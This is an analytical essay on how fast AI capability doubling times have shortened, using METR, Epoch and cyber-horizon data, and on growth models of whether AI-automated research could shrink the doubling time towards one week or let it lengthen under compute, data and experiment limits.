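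Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than the earlier rate of about eight. Five points correspond roughly to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so this would shorten the doubling time from seven and a half months to four. That conversion comes from models in METR's data, so the resulting doubling times can't independently confirm METR's. The relative speed-up doesn't depend on the conversion, and it is similar in METR's data, where growth since 2023 was 1.5 times as fast as the average since 2019, and growth since 2024 was 2.2 times as fast.

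The date of the break is less certain than the change in speed. A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, and a few unusually strong or weak models can move the bend by months. The estimated date, April 2024, is five months before OpenAI introduced reasoning models, so it is not clear evidence that they caused the change.

Since then, the index has risen fairly steadily, at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. This is 17% faster, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.3 months to 3.7. Marcus points out that even Claude Mythos Preview, which caused alarm when it appeared on METR's chart, was close to the ECI trend.

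Only the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR found on Anthropic's own index suggests a large second acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's broader conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR cautioned that the index could exaggerate the gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

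The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no change in the rate afterwards. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Adding them raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9 times, a modest change given how wide METR's interval is. Naam adds that much of the publicly visible acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. A company that starts behind can temporarily improve faster than the frontier, so its doubling time should not be taken as the whole field's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

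### Cybersecurity and answers without written reasoning

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, applies the time-horizon idea to cybersecurity. It first estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubled every eight months, and later shortened this to 4.7 months. Newer models then did better than either trend predicted. The two estimates correspond to growth by factors of 2.8 and 5.9 a year, so forecasts based on them would differ by a factor of two after 12 months. The newer results could mean that the doubling time has shortened again, or that there was a single jump in capability. A few more models at regular intervals would be enough to tell the difference.

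Time horizons have grown much more slowly for models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. The forum post *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this on 43 benchmarks from different fields. Recent models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, and that horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. METR's horizon, which is measured on models that can reason in writing and use tools, has grown several times as fast, so testing only immediate answers would have missed most of that growth.

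### Where the series agree

The table compares the series' doubling times in months. The ECI rows use a conversion of five points per doubling, and the OpenAI row comes from the rough calculation above.

| Series | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 50% horizon | since 2019 | 6.5 |
| METR, 50% horizon | 2023–2025 | 4.3 |
| METR, 50% horizon | 2024–2025 | 2.9 |
| METR, November 2026 update | newest estimate | 3.6 |
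| ECI, converted | before April 2024 | 7.5 |
| ECI, converted | after April 2024 | 4 |
| Cyber horizon | first estimate | 8 |
| Cyber horizon | later estimate | 4.7 |
| OpenAI research tasks, 50% horizon | March–October 2026 | 5 |
| Horizon without written reasoning | since 2019 | 12 |

For each of METR's horizon, the ECI and the cyber horizon, every later estimate of the doubling time is shorter than the first, although METR's newest figure of 3.6 months is longer than its 2.9 months for 2024–2025. The estimates for these three measures before the speed-up were six and a half to eight months. For models that can reason and use tools, the recent estimates at 50% reliability are all between about three and five months. A forecaster today therefore has better grounds for assuming a doubling time of four months than for using the long-run average of METR's data.

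This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the rows were independent. The series mostly test the same few families of models, and developers train those models heavily on coding and mathematics, which also make up much of the tests. If progress sped up on checkable tasks such as these but not on everything else, nearly every row would still look the same. OpenAI's figures come closest to an independent check because they cover real work, and they agree with the other series at 50% reliability but not at 80%.

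## Whether the doubling time is likely to shrink or lengthen

Recent measurements put the doubling time of several AI capabilities at about four months. It should shrink if AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI, and lengthen if the easiest improvements run out or developers can no longer add as much computing power each year. Published estimates differ on which effect will be larger.

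### Research effort and harder ideas

Economists usually study this question with a model of "semi-endogenous" growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Research drives progress in the model, but steady progress requires research effort to keep growing:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and δ is a constant that sets the speed. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because many of them pursue the same ideas. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of A is δ · R^λ / A^β. If λ and β are both 1, developers have to double research effort each time efficiency doubles to keep the growth rate the same.

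So far, most research effort has come from people, and their number has grown roughly exponentially. When research effort grows exponentially, the growth rate of efficiency settles at r times the growth rate of effort, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. For example, if research effort doubles every ten months and r is 1.25, efficiency doubles every eight months. Efficiency can grow exponentially at any value of r as long as research effort does too, so a steady doubling time in the past doesn't show that ideas have stayed equally easy to find.

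Once AI supplies all the research labour, r determines whether the doubling time shrinks or lengthens. With a fixed number of chips, doubling efficiency lets developers run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it keeps rising if r is above 1 and keeps falling if r is below 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates both cases with AI systems that each write one research paper a month. The example starts with one system, the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of systems. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3, 4.5 months and so on. If each takes 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5, 1.1 months and so on, and efficiency reaches infinity after eight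 months.

### Published estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research. They divide the past growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. Tadepalli compares his estimate with those in four earlier publications: the Forethought report; Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), *Estimating Idea Production*; Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*; and Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. The last column shows how long each doubling would take relative to the one before if AI did all the research on fixed compute and λ were 1.

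| Source | Field | r (interval) | Next doubling time ÷ last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 1.15 |
| Tadepalli | efficiency on fixed AI tasks | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 0.96 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 0.89 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 0.87 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 0.72 |
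| Forethought | judgement based on several fields | 1–4 | 1 to 0.59 |

Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, and that result depends on what counts as research effort. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) quotes an r of 0.95 for OpenAI from Ho and Whitfill's work, in a model that counts experimental compute as well as staff. In Tadepalli's figures, OpenAI's staff grew at a rate of 0.85 per year, or 2.3x, and including experimental compute raises the growth rate of research effort to about 1.15. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, a rate of 1.10, r is 1.3 when only staff are counted and just under 1 when experimental compute is included. The same growth in efficiency therefore implies acceleration or slowdown, depending on whether researchers or their experiments limit progress.

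Forethought's range of 1 to 4 involves a good deal of judgement. The measured values it draws on run from 0.8 for chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles, with 1.4 for image recognition. Forethought then raises the estimate, perhaps by a factor of two, because these measurements leave out improvements made after the main training run. It allows perhaps another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures don't capture.

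All these values come from periods when researchers had more computing power every year. Each increase in scale may have opened up new easy improvements, which would not happen on fixed hardware. Forethought therefore lowers its range to about 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware. This range matters for self-sustaining acceleration, and it allows the doubling time to either shrink or lengthen.

### From four months to one week

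Suppose that AI does all the research, compute is fixed, λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. Each later doubling then takes 2^−(1−1/r) times as long as the one before it.

| r | Change with each doubling | Doublings until the doubling time is one week | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 15% longer | never | never |
| 1 | none | never | never |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 63 | 7 years |
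| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 25 | 35 months |
| 1.89 | 28% shorter | 9 | 13 to 14 months |

In this model, the doubling time changes at a constant rate. It shrinks by about 3.3 days a month if r is 1.2 and by 8.5 days if r is 1.89. If r is 0.83, it grows by 4.6 days a month and takes 63 years to reach ten years. These differences are easy to miss early on. With r at 1.2, the doubling time would fall from 122 days to 102 in the first six months, a change smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for models since 2023 (an interval of 107 to 161 days).

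For a given r, the time needed for any number of doublings is proportional to the length of the first. If the first doubling took eight months instead of four, 25 doublings at r = 1.2 would take 70 months instead of 35. If it took ten years, they would take 87 years.

It is also unclear whether four months is the right starting point. Forethought estimates that software efficiency now doubles about every six months. It guesses that full automation would cut this to a month or two, because the chips used to train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But the first systems able to replace human researchers might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

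A sudden increase in the research workforce can matter more than whether r is above 1. In Forethought's example, the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, so each doubling takes longer than the last. The first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and efficiency still rises 32-fold in ten months. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes four months, doublings get faster, but fewer than three fit into ten months. Efficiency therefore rises more over the first year in the case where progress is slowing.

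Duplicated effort also slows the shrinking of the doubling time. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.2, the doubling time shrinks by only 6% with each doubling and takes 67 months to reach one week, instead of 35. This effect can't be detected from estimates of r, because r depends only on the ratio of λ to β.

### How strong the feedback is today

AI does not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether its present contribution is large enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Their condition has three parts:

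returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Each part is an elasticity for one step of the loop. Better algorithms raise capability, more capable AI adds research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both grow about 3x a year. At that value, the threshold is about 15% more research effort per ECI point.

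Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. By this estimate, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

The actual gain per point seems to have been smaller. The index rose by 16 points between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Early studies found no clear benefit from AI for engineers' productivity, but Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain, which is 9% per point over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4% per point. To meet the threshold throughout the period, productivity would have had to rise about ninefold.

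The 9% figure is an average, which makes the comparison less decisive. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the gain would be 19% per point, well above the threshold. The threshold also depends on r. With Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.89 for language models, it falls to about 8%, and the reported 9% would just exceed it. With the chess value of 0.83, it rises to almost 19%. Faster engineers also do not speed up research proportionally, because research depends on experiments too. The evidence best supports feedback below the threshold, but a threefold error in the productivity survey or a different r could change that conclusion or make it much firmer.

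The feedback is probably getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. But the OpenAI figure also means that research effort may now be growing much faster than 3x a year. If algorithmic progress has not sped up by as much, the returns to research have fallen.

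Experiments on AI agents provide some evidence of such diminishing returns. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model on which people compete to set records. Each 1% gain in speed from human contributors cost about $2,500. The agents' first improvements cost less, but spending more than a few thousand dollars per run brought almost no further gain.

AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose that training has two steps, each using half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no compute, the total would fall by only half, so efficiency would double once and then stop improving. Some methods are close to a natural limit. Software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become only twice as efficient. For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which the doubling time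 shrinks and then lengthens again once the unimproved parts use most of the compute.

Even a lasting acceleration in algorithmic efficiency might not speed up AI's progress on every kind of task. If AI improves mainly at work that programs can check, the doubling time measured on coding tasks could shrink while the doubling time that matters for most of the economy stays the same.

### Capability and efficiency

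Tadepalli objects to treating research effort as a single total, because enough first-year computer science students could then replace a leading AI researcher, which he finds implausible. His model divides research into tasks that cannot fully substitute for one another. He defines capability as the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much work AI does on them with a given amount of compute.

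Self-sustaining acceleration requires the returns to both capability and efficiency to exceed 1. If AI becomes extremely efficient but can do only half of the tasks, people still have to do the rest. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far tasks can replace one another, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks would raise research output only about sixfold. If instead AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more work.

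For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 a year by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86, which gives returns of 1.07. For capability, he starts from METR's time horizon and task lengths. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that people still do, and he attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to compute. This gives returns of 3.45, far above the threshold, though the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

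Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37%, only the capability condition failed in 7%, and both failed in 7%. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of self-sustaining acceleration, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence and the model omits important constraints. The more robust result is that efficiency had lower returns than capability in 80% of the draws.

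Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress met both conditions, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli's value for efficiency is a weighted average of four estimates, which on their own would give returns of 1.36, 1.15, 1.07 and 0.10. The lowest counts only language-model improvements that help equally at every scale. Without it, the average would be about 1.26. But if compute stopped growing, the lowest estimate might be the most relevant, because the gains in the other three partly came from training larger models. Cunningham and colleagues point out, however, that developers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have more compute each year. With a fixed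 amount, they might look for and find different methods.

The evidence for capability is also thin. The 60% figure is based on 15 METR tasks that took people more than four hours. Including all tasks over one hour lowers that figure to about 30% and reduces the capability returns to 1.37. A value of 1.37 would still meet the condition, but with much less room for error.

Returns barely above 1 would also produce very slow acceleration. If the estimate of 1.07 is right and efficiency initially doubles every four months, the doubling time would take seven years and 63 doublings to fall to one week. Even if returns meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, they would therefore not cause a sudden explosion unless they are well above the central estimate.

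### Why the two calculations differ

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback is probably too weak today, while Tadepalli's central estimates lie just above his threshold. These results are compatible because Cunningham and colleagues estimate the effect of one more point of capability now, while Tadepalli calculates what happens eventually if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks at the recent rate. The stage matters because doubling AI's contribution adds only 10% to total research effort when AI supplies a tenth of it, but almost doubles the total when AI supplies nearly all of it.

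They also measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reported productivity gains and base their returns to research on training efficiency. Tadepalli uses time horizons and mainly the efficiency of running models, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run. He leaves experimental compute out of his main model. Cunningham and colleagues count it as part of research effort, though they have no reliable figures for how companies divide their spending.

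In a METR study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (a person with an unusually good forecasting record) gave 8%. Tripling the growth rate would cut a doubling time of about three months to one month. These forecasts predate much of the evidence from 2026, including the rapid rise in OpenAI's use of AI for research.

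### What slower compute growth would do

A longer doubling time could come from slower growth in compute. Whitfill and colleagues model the time horizon as depending on training compute and algorithms, and assume that progress in algorithms depends only on experimental compute. If experiments and training keep the same shares of total compute, then

growth rate of time horizon = c · growth rate of compute

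where c is a constant. If compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too, and a doubling time of four months becomes eight. In a variant that also counts human researchers, whose number keeps growing at the old rate, horizon growth falls by 45%, which gives a little over seven months.

For the doubling time to lengthen from four months to ten years, growth would have to slow thirtyfold. If compute now grows 5x a year, its growth would have to fall to about 5.5% a year. Spending that merely stopped rising would have a much smaller effect, because improvements in chips' performance per dollar would still make compute grow about 1.49x a year. On a log scale, that is a quarter of the present growth rate, so the doubling time would be about 16 months.

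To test one part of their theoretical model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The time horizon rose with training compute roughly as they predicted, with some flattening among the largest models. But their theoretical model does not explain why the horizon has grown about twice as fast since 2024 as its average since 2019, because growth in training compute has not sped up to match. Something else must have contributed, probably including the extra compute that reasoning models use while answering. Compute growth is therefore a reasonable guide to how far a slowdown could go, but the doubling time can change even if compute growth stays the same.

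The model also assumes that compute for experiments is the only limit on progress, so adding AI researchers does not help and a software-driven explosion cannot occur. It can therefore show what follows if compute is the bottleneck, but it is not evidence that compute is the bottleneck.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans as the press reported them in 2025, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Delays are longer for more distant milestones because more of the growth towards them takes place after the slowdown. If additional compute also brings diminishing returns, as the flattening in the largest models might suggest, the delay in reaching a week-long horizon grows from two years to seven. That forecast now looks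 wrong, since press accounts say that models could finish tasks of about a working week by November 2026.

Even if compute and the number of researchers both stopped growing now, and AI added no research labour, the doubling time would lengthen to ten years only gradually. Suppose that r and λ are both 1, and that algorithmic efficiency currently doubles every 7.6 months. With constant research effort, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, so the next four would take nine and a half years in total, and the fifth would take about ten years by itself.

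### Limits on power, money, data and experiments

Money is the clearest limit on compute, because most of the growth in compute has come from higher spending. If training costs keep growing 3.5x a year, a company that spends $1 billion on a training run today would spend $150 billion on one in four years. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies finance their spending largely through outside investment, so a change in investors' expectations could slow spending long before further growth became impossible. They also describe a feedback loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. Spending could therefore keep growing at its present rate for longer than current revenues suggest, but it cannot grow faster than the economy forever.

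Limited power and local opposition can delay data centres even when the money is available. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects because of local resistance, according to a press report that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. These cancellations slow the growth of compute, but restrictions would have to be far wider to bring that growth close to the 5.5% a year that a ten-year doubling time requires.

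Researchers disagree about how much algorithmic progress depends on better data. Beren Millidge, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, argues that most of it does. If so, some past gains were one-off, since developers can remove low-quality text from a training set only once. But they can keep creating new practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and AI can help write them. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the same data, in which case a shortage of data would matter less.

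Of these limits, experimental compute matters most to whether the doubling time will shrink, because even a very large AI workforce must test its ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily research labour and compute can replace each other. When they counted all research compute, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so extra researchers could largely make up for missing compute. When they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models, it was about zero, so extra researchers would add almost nothing without more compute.

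The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments reveal enough about how large models will behave. Forethought argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more of them on the same chips. It points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI systems doing research could also catch design mistakes before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. But if a method's value shows only in the largest models, running more small experiments helps little, because the largest training runs keep growing. There is evidence that many past improvements worked better at larger scale, so this obstacle is serious, though unproven. Long training runs also limit how quickly one model can help build the next.

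### S-curves and the distance to the ceiling

Nothing can double forever, so many people expect AI progress to follow an S-curve, with rapid growth in the middle and a plateau at the end. This is almost certainly right in the long run. The reply is that early data cannot locate the bend, which is also why METR declined to fit such a curve to its time horizons. The simplest S-curve, the logistic, shows how little the early data contain:

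dA/dt = k · A · (1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling. When A is far below K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. Suppose that k corresponds to a doubling time of four months. A ceiling 100 times the present level makes today's doubling time about one day longer than it would be without a ceiling, and a ceiling 1,000 times the present level makes it about three hours longer. No current measurement of AI progress is precise enough to tell these two cases apart.

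Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the slowdown by only 13 months. Growth falls to half its initial rate after a little over two years with the lower ceiling and a little over three with the higher one. A year before either point, the doubling time would have lengthened only from 4 months to about 4.5, which is well within the usual error of the estimates, so there would be little warning. The lack of a visible slowdown is therefore weak evidence against a nearby ceiling, and knowing that a ceiling exists helps very little in predicting the next few years.

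For software on fixed hardware, r must eventually fall to zero, because further research achieves nothing at the physical limit. Forethought sees no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability. It notes that the first AI systems able to automate AI research will probably need far more computation for training than a person's brain uses while they grow up, which suggests that much more efficient learning is possible. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden based their estimates of the limits on interviews about how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the brain. In a discussion of the paper, one of them accepted that the uncertainty is much wider than their simulations assumed.

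The distance to the limit determines which paths to a one-week doubling time are possible. With r at 1.89, getting there takes nine doublings, which is a 500-fold improvement in efficiency on the same chips. With r at 1.2, it takes 25 doublings, an improvement of more than 30 million times, and r would have to stay at 1.2 throughout. A ceiling of 10,000 times the starting efficiency would allow the faster path but stop the slower one after about 13 doublings, when the doubling time was still almost four weeks.

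## How short a doubling time could become

The growth equations used so far put no lower limit on the doubling time, because in them every improvement contributes to the next one immediately. In practice, developers have to train, test and deploy a better AI system before it can help build its successor. Ord focuses on this delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and shows that the generation time, the length of one round of the feedback loop, determines whether growth can be singular.

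A continuous equation works well when the rounds are very short. Ord's example is a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps that people barely notice. When a round takes months, the steps are too long to ignore.

### Generation time and the gain per round

Let T_n be the time that round n takes and A_n the level of capability or efficiency at the end of it. The doubling time during that round is

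D_n = T_n / log2(A_n / A_(n−1))

that is, the length of the round divided by the number of doublings it contains. A one-week doubling time with 13-week rounds therefore requires 13 doublings per round, an 8,192-fold improvement. If each round only doubles capability, it has to take one week. The table gives the gain per round that different round lengths require.

| Length of a round | Gain needed for a four-month doubling time | Gain needed for a one-week doubling time |
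|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| 1 day | 0.6% | 10% |
| 1 week | 4% | 2 times |
| 1 month | 19% | 20 times |
| 13 weeks | 1.7 times | 8,192 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 5 × 10^15 times |
| 10 years | 1 billion times | about 10^157 times |

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) equates about 13 orders of magnitude of effective compute with four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On that scale, the 8,192-fold gain would amount to slightly more than one such jump every 13 weeks. OpenAI took just over four years to make two, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

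With steps this large, a doubling time is also misleading. Capability would stay the same for 13 weeks and then jump all at once, rather than double each week. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models improvements that arrive at random, with an average growth rate that corresponds to a doubling time of 4.5 months at the start. The average wait for the first doubling was about four months if each improvement was 1%, but 15 months if each was tenfold.

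### Why a falling doubling time does not imply singular growth

Suppose that capability starts at 1, that every round takes 13 weeks and that each round adds the square of the present level.

| Round | Level at the end | Gain | Doubling time in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 times | 13 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 times | 8.2 |
| 3 | 42 | 7 times | 4.6 |
| 4 | 1,806 | 43 times | 2.4 |
| 5 | about 3.3 million | 1,807 times | 1.2 |
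| 6 | about 10^13 | 3.3 million times | 0.6 |

The doubling time roughly halves with every round and approaches zero. But capability never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. In the matching continuous equation, dA/dt = A² with time measured in rounds, capability reaches infinity after 13 weeks, while in the version with rounds it has only doubled by then. Ord concludes that a doubling time falling towards zero shows that growth is super-exponential, but not that it is singular.

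Li and colleagues reach the same result with a model in which progress is continuous but improvements take effect only after a fixed delay. Any such delay, however short, prevents capability from becoming infinite, but it doesn't by itself rule out a one-week doubling time. If the returns to research r are above 1, the growth rate is eventually multiplied by about r during each delay. With their illustrative value of r = 1.386 and a delay of 13 weeks, the doubling time would shrink by 28% per quarter and fall from four months to one week in a little over two years.

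### Ord's theorem

Rounds can also get shorter as AI improves. Ord proves that growth is then singular if and only if two conditions hold. The generation times must add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up to infinity. In symbols, with ΔA_n for the gain in round n,

ΣT_n < ∞ and ΣΔA_n = ∞

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. If the gains have a finite total, capability stays below a ceiling however many rounds there are. But if the generation times have a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and capability passes every finite level before then.

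Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before, meets both conditions. The generation times add up to

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

and speed doubles in every round without limit, so it becomes infinite at the end of year four. Most of the doublings come at the very end. The eighth round is the first to take less than a week, and it begins only 11 days before the singularity.

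A minimum generation time changes this outcome. If chipmakers need at least three months to bring out each new generation, the rounds take 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 years. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and their speed keeps doubling every three months.

For growth to be singular, the generation times must also shrink quickly enough. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that growth is still singular if the machines of generation n are n² times as fast as the first. If the first generation takes two years, all the generations together then take about 3.3 years. If the machines are only n times as fast, the generations take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on, and the total is infinite even though the terms approach zero.

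Whether growth is singular hardly depends on the size of each round's gain, as one of Ord's comparisons shows. In one loop, round n takes 1/n of the time of the first round and multiplies A by 2^A. In the other, round n takes 1/n^1.01 of that time and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second loop is singular, meaning that A becomes infinite in a finite time. But if the first round takes 13 weeks and A starts at 1, A has more than 600 digits within 28 weeks in the first loop. In the second, A takes 25 years to become infinite and has gained only about 160 units after 20 years. A singular process can therefore be far slower for years than one that never becomes infinite.

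### How long the loops take

AI can feed back into its own development through several loops, with rounds that last from seconds to decades. Ord describes the loops with the shortest and longest rounds, and Forethought describes most of those in between.

| Loop | What a round requires | Length of a round |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding (the instructions and tools around a model) | writing and testing new software | seconds to a day |
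| Other post-training, such as fine-tuning | further training of an existing model | days to months |
| Pretraining | training a new model from scratch | about 3 months |
| Chip technology | changing factory processes and printing new chips | many months |
| Chip production | building new factories | years |
| New lithography (the machines that print circuits onto chips) | inventing a successor to today's extreme-ultraviolet machines | decades |

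Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a March 2025 figure of three months for training the most advanced models, and an interval of one to two years between frontier models. The interval is longer than the training time because developers also need time to find the improvements that go into the next model. Developers don't routinely publish either duration.

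Release dates are a poor measure of how long a pretraining round takes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, but outsiders can't tell from the dates whether Anthropic trained it from scratch or mainly improved an existing model. A company may release several models during one pretraining round, or spend longer on a round than the time between two releases.

Forethought distinguishes three types of intelligence explosion by which feedback loops AI has to drive. A software explosion needs only better algorithms and training methods, and its main delay is the time it takes to train new models. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chip designs and manufacturing methods, which add many months. A full-stack explosion also needs robots to build the chip factories, which adds years.

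The slower types are more likely to accelerate once they have begun. Ignoring human obstacles such as regulation, Forethought roughly estimates the probability of acceleration at 50% for software alone, 75% with chip technology and 90% for the full stack. It rates the full stack highest because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so returns do not diminish much unless raw materials become scarce. In Forethought's gradual scenario, only the full stack is strong enough to sustain acceleration. Progress then starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and speeds up until the doubling time is a few months or less.

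These loops also have different amounts of room for improvement. Forethought estimates that software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, or 40 doublings, before it reaches physical limits. Chip technology would add 20 doublings, and chip production about 17 with the energy available on Earth. At one doubling a week, software would go through its 40 doublings in nine months.

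### Could the fast loops do it alone?

If a scaffolding or post-training loop ran one round a day, gains of only 10% per round would double capability every week. Forethought considers even a doubling time of about a day conceivable, which would be roughly 100 times as fast as recent progress, partly because developers could implement and test some post-training improvements within a day. For chip production, it points out that fruit flies, and so their brains, can double in number within days, although a fly's brain is much less flexible than a computer chip. Forethought presents the one-day doubling time as a theoretical limit rather than a forecast.

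A fast loop may soon run out of improvements. If an agent keeps redesigning its own scaffolding while the model inside stays the same, Ord expects some gains but thinks they are very unlikely to continue without limit. Forethought cites an estimate that selected post-training improvements were equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute. A gain of that size would sustain one doubling a week for between two and five weeks. Developers can combine several such improvements, but sustaining that pace through a 13-week training run would require an 8,192-fold gain from post-training alone. A one-week doubling time is therefore much more likely to last a few weeks than a year.

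Forethought agrees that post-training will eventually bring diminishing returns, after which the time needed to train new models limits the pace. But it argues that by then the fast loops would have produced AI good enough to shorten the slow ones.

### Overlapping rounds

Developers can begin a round before the previous one finishes. Suppose a company starts a 13-week training run every week. After the first 13 weeks, it gets a new model every week, and if each is twice as capable as the one before, the doubling time is one week.

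However, each model would have to be 8,192 times as capable as the best model that existed when its training began, and each of the 13 runs would have only a thirteenth of the company's training chips. Overlapping runs make releases more frequent without making the feedback faster. For the same reason, the delay in Li and colleagues' model matters even though progress there is continuous.

Overlap does help with the part of a round that comes before training. Researchers can look for better algorithms while the current model is still training, so the search and the training together need not take a year or more.

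### Shortening the training runs

Developers choose how long to train a model, and faster progress would push them towards shorter runs, because a model that takes months to train might be outdated by the time it is ready. They can also use better algorithms to shorten training. In Forethought's example, a developer with a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could use a factor of 3 to cut a two-month run to about three weeks and the remaining factor of 10 to make the model more capable.

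Shortening training runs can mean giving up only a modest amount of capability. In Forethought's central estimate, the pace of progress doubles after about five doublings of software efficiency if retraining takes no time. With retraining it takes six, because one doubling goes into halving the length of the run. Going from a four-month doubling time to one week would then take about 25 doublings of efficiency instead of 21, and a 13-week training run would shrink to about five days. Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very fast. For example, it would take two doublings to double the pace if one would have been enough without retraining.

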